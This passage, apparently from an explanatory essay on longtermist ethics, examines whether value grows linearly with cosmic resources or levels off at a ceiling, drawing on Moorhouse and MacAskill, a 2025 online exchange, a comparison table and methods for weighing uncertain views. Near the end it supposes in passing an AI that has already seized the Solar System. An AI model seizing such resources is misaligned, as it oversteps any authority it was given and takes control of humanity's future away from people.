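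e^(−B/K) · (1 − e^(−x/K)).

The aliens make humanity's whole contribution smaller, but that contribution still levels off once x reaches a few times K. A huge universe therefore makes only some views with a ceiling almost linear.

Where the argument works, an AI with such a view might stop expanding after a few stars if it thought it was alone, but keep going if it believed aliens had produced vast amounts of good beyond the event horizon.

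A ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that much then depends on whether we count good and bad things separately. If we do, with a similar ceiling on each, good things soon stop adding much, but a small amount of harm still matters. Suppose that one good solar system is enough to get halfway to the ceiling, and that a civilisation fills all 10^22 reachable stars. If one part in 10^22 of what it creates is bad, the harm equals a solar system's worth, and the future scores less than half the maximum. On this view, taking more stars could easily make things worse.

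If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, a future with some harm can still score well. But a future with a million galaxies of suffering, a million galaxies of equally strong happiness and one good solar system would also score above 0.5. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that implausible, and conclude that most of the value we could achieve probably lies in a narrow range of futures.

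In a 2025 online exchange, a critic asked why it matters whether value is linear in resources. The critic argued that even if each extra star adds less value than the one before, distant stars could still matter enormously if the limit on total value is high enough. The reply was that people who believe in such a limit usually do so because of common sense, which would put it very low by cosmic standards. A common-sense utopia in the Solar System would then achieve more than half of the maximum value.

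The table compares these positions. For the two views with a ceiling, the score is 1 − 2^(−n/h), where n is the number of good solar systems and h is the number needed to reach half the ceiling.

| View | One good solar system | One good galaxy | All reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10^-22 | 5 × 10^-11 | 1 |
| Low ceiling, halfway with one solar system | 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
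| High ceiling, halfway with a billion galaxies | 1.4 × 10^-21 | 7 × 10^-10 | Almost 1 |

The critic is right that a ceiling alone doesn't make distant resources unimportant. The reply gives a good reason to expect a low ceiling if the case for having one rests on common sense. But the same person also mentioned that some versions of decision theory need a ceiling to handle infinite gambles, and that reason doesn't determine how high the ceiling should be.

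If there is a low ceiling on value, distant resources hardly matter, so it makes little difference whether they are limited. If the ceiling is high, they matter until total value gets close to it. On the linear view, value grows in proportion to resources, so a finite supply sets the most value anyone could achieve, and doubling the supply would double that maximum.

### When people are unsure or disagree

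Someone unsure whether value grows in proportion to resources (the linear view) or soon levels off (a low-ceiling view) has to decide how much weight to give each view. One method is to assume that the best future is better than extinction by the same amount on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that the size of the universe would then affect the weights. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, the value of one solar system on the linear view would have fallen by the same factor, relative to its value on a low-ceiling view. If resources were unlimited, it would fall to zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it absurd for a discovery in astronomy to make the linear view irrelevant, and they find other methods more plausible.

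People with different views might also divide the resources, as in the settlement that Nardo imagines. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* suggests that people with linear preferences may end up controlling most resources, because they would be more willing to trade guaranteed resources near Earth for a chance at larger ones farther away, which someone else might already occupy.

If people could trade local stars for distant resources, the local stars could go to those with the least need to use them up. But Forethought is very unsure what people will want in the long run, and an AI that had already seized the Solar System might have no reason to trade. The trade would also work only while distant resources were hard to get, because nobody would need to give up the Sun to get more if everyone could have unlimited resources at once.
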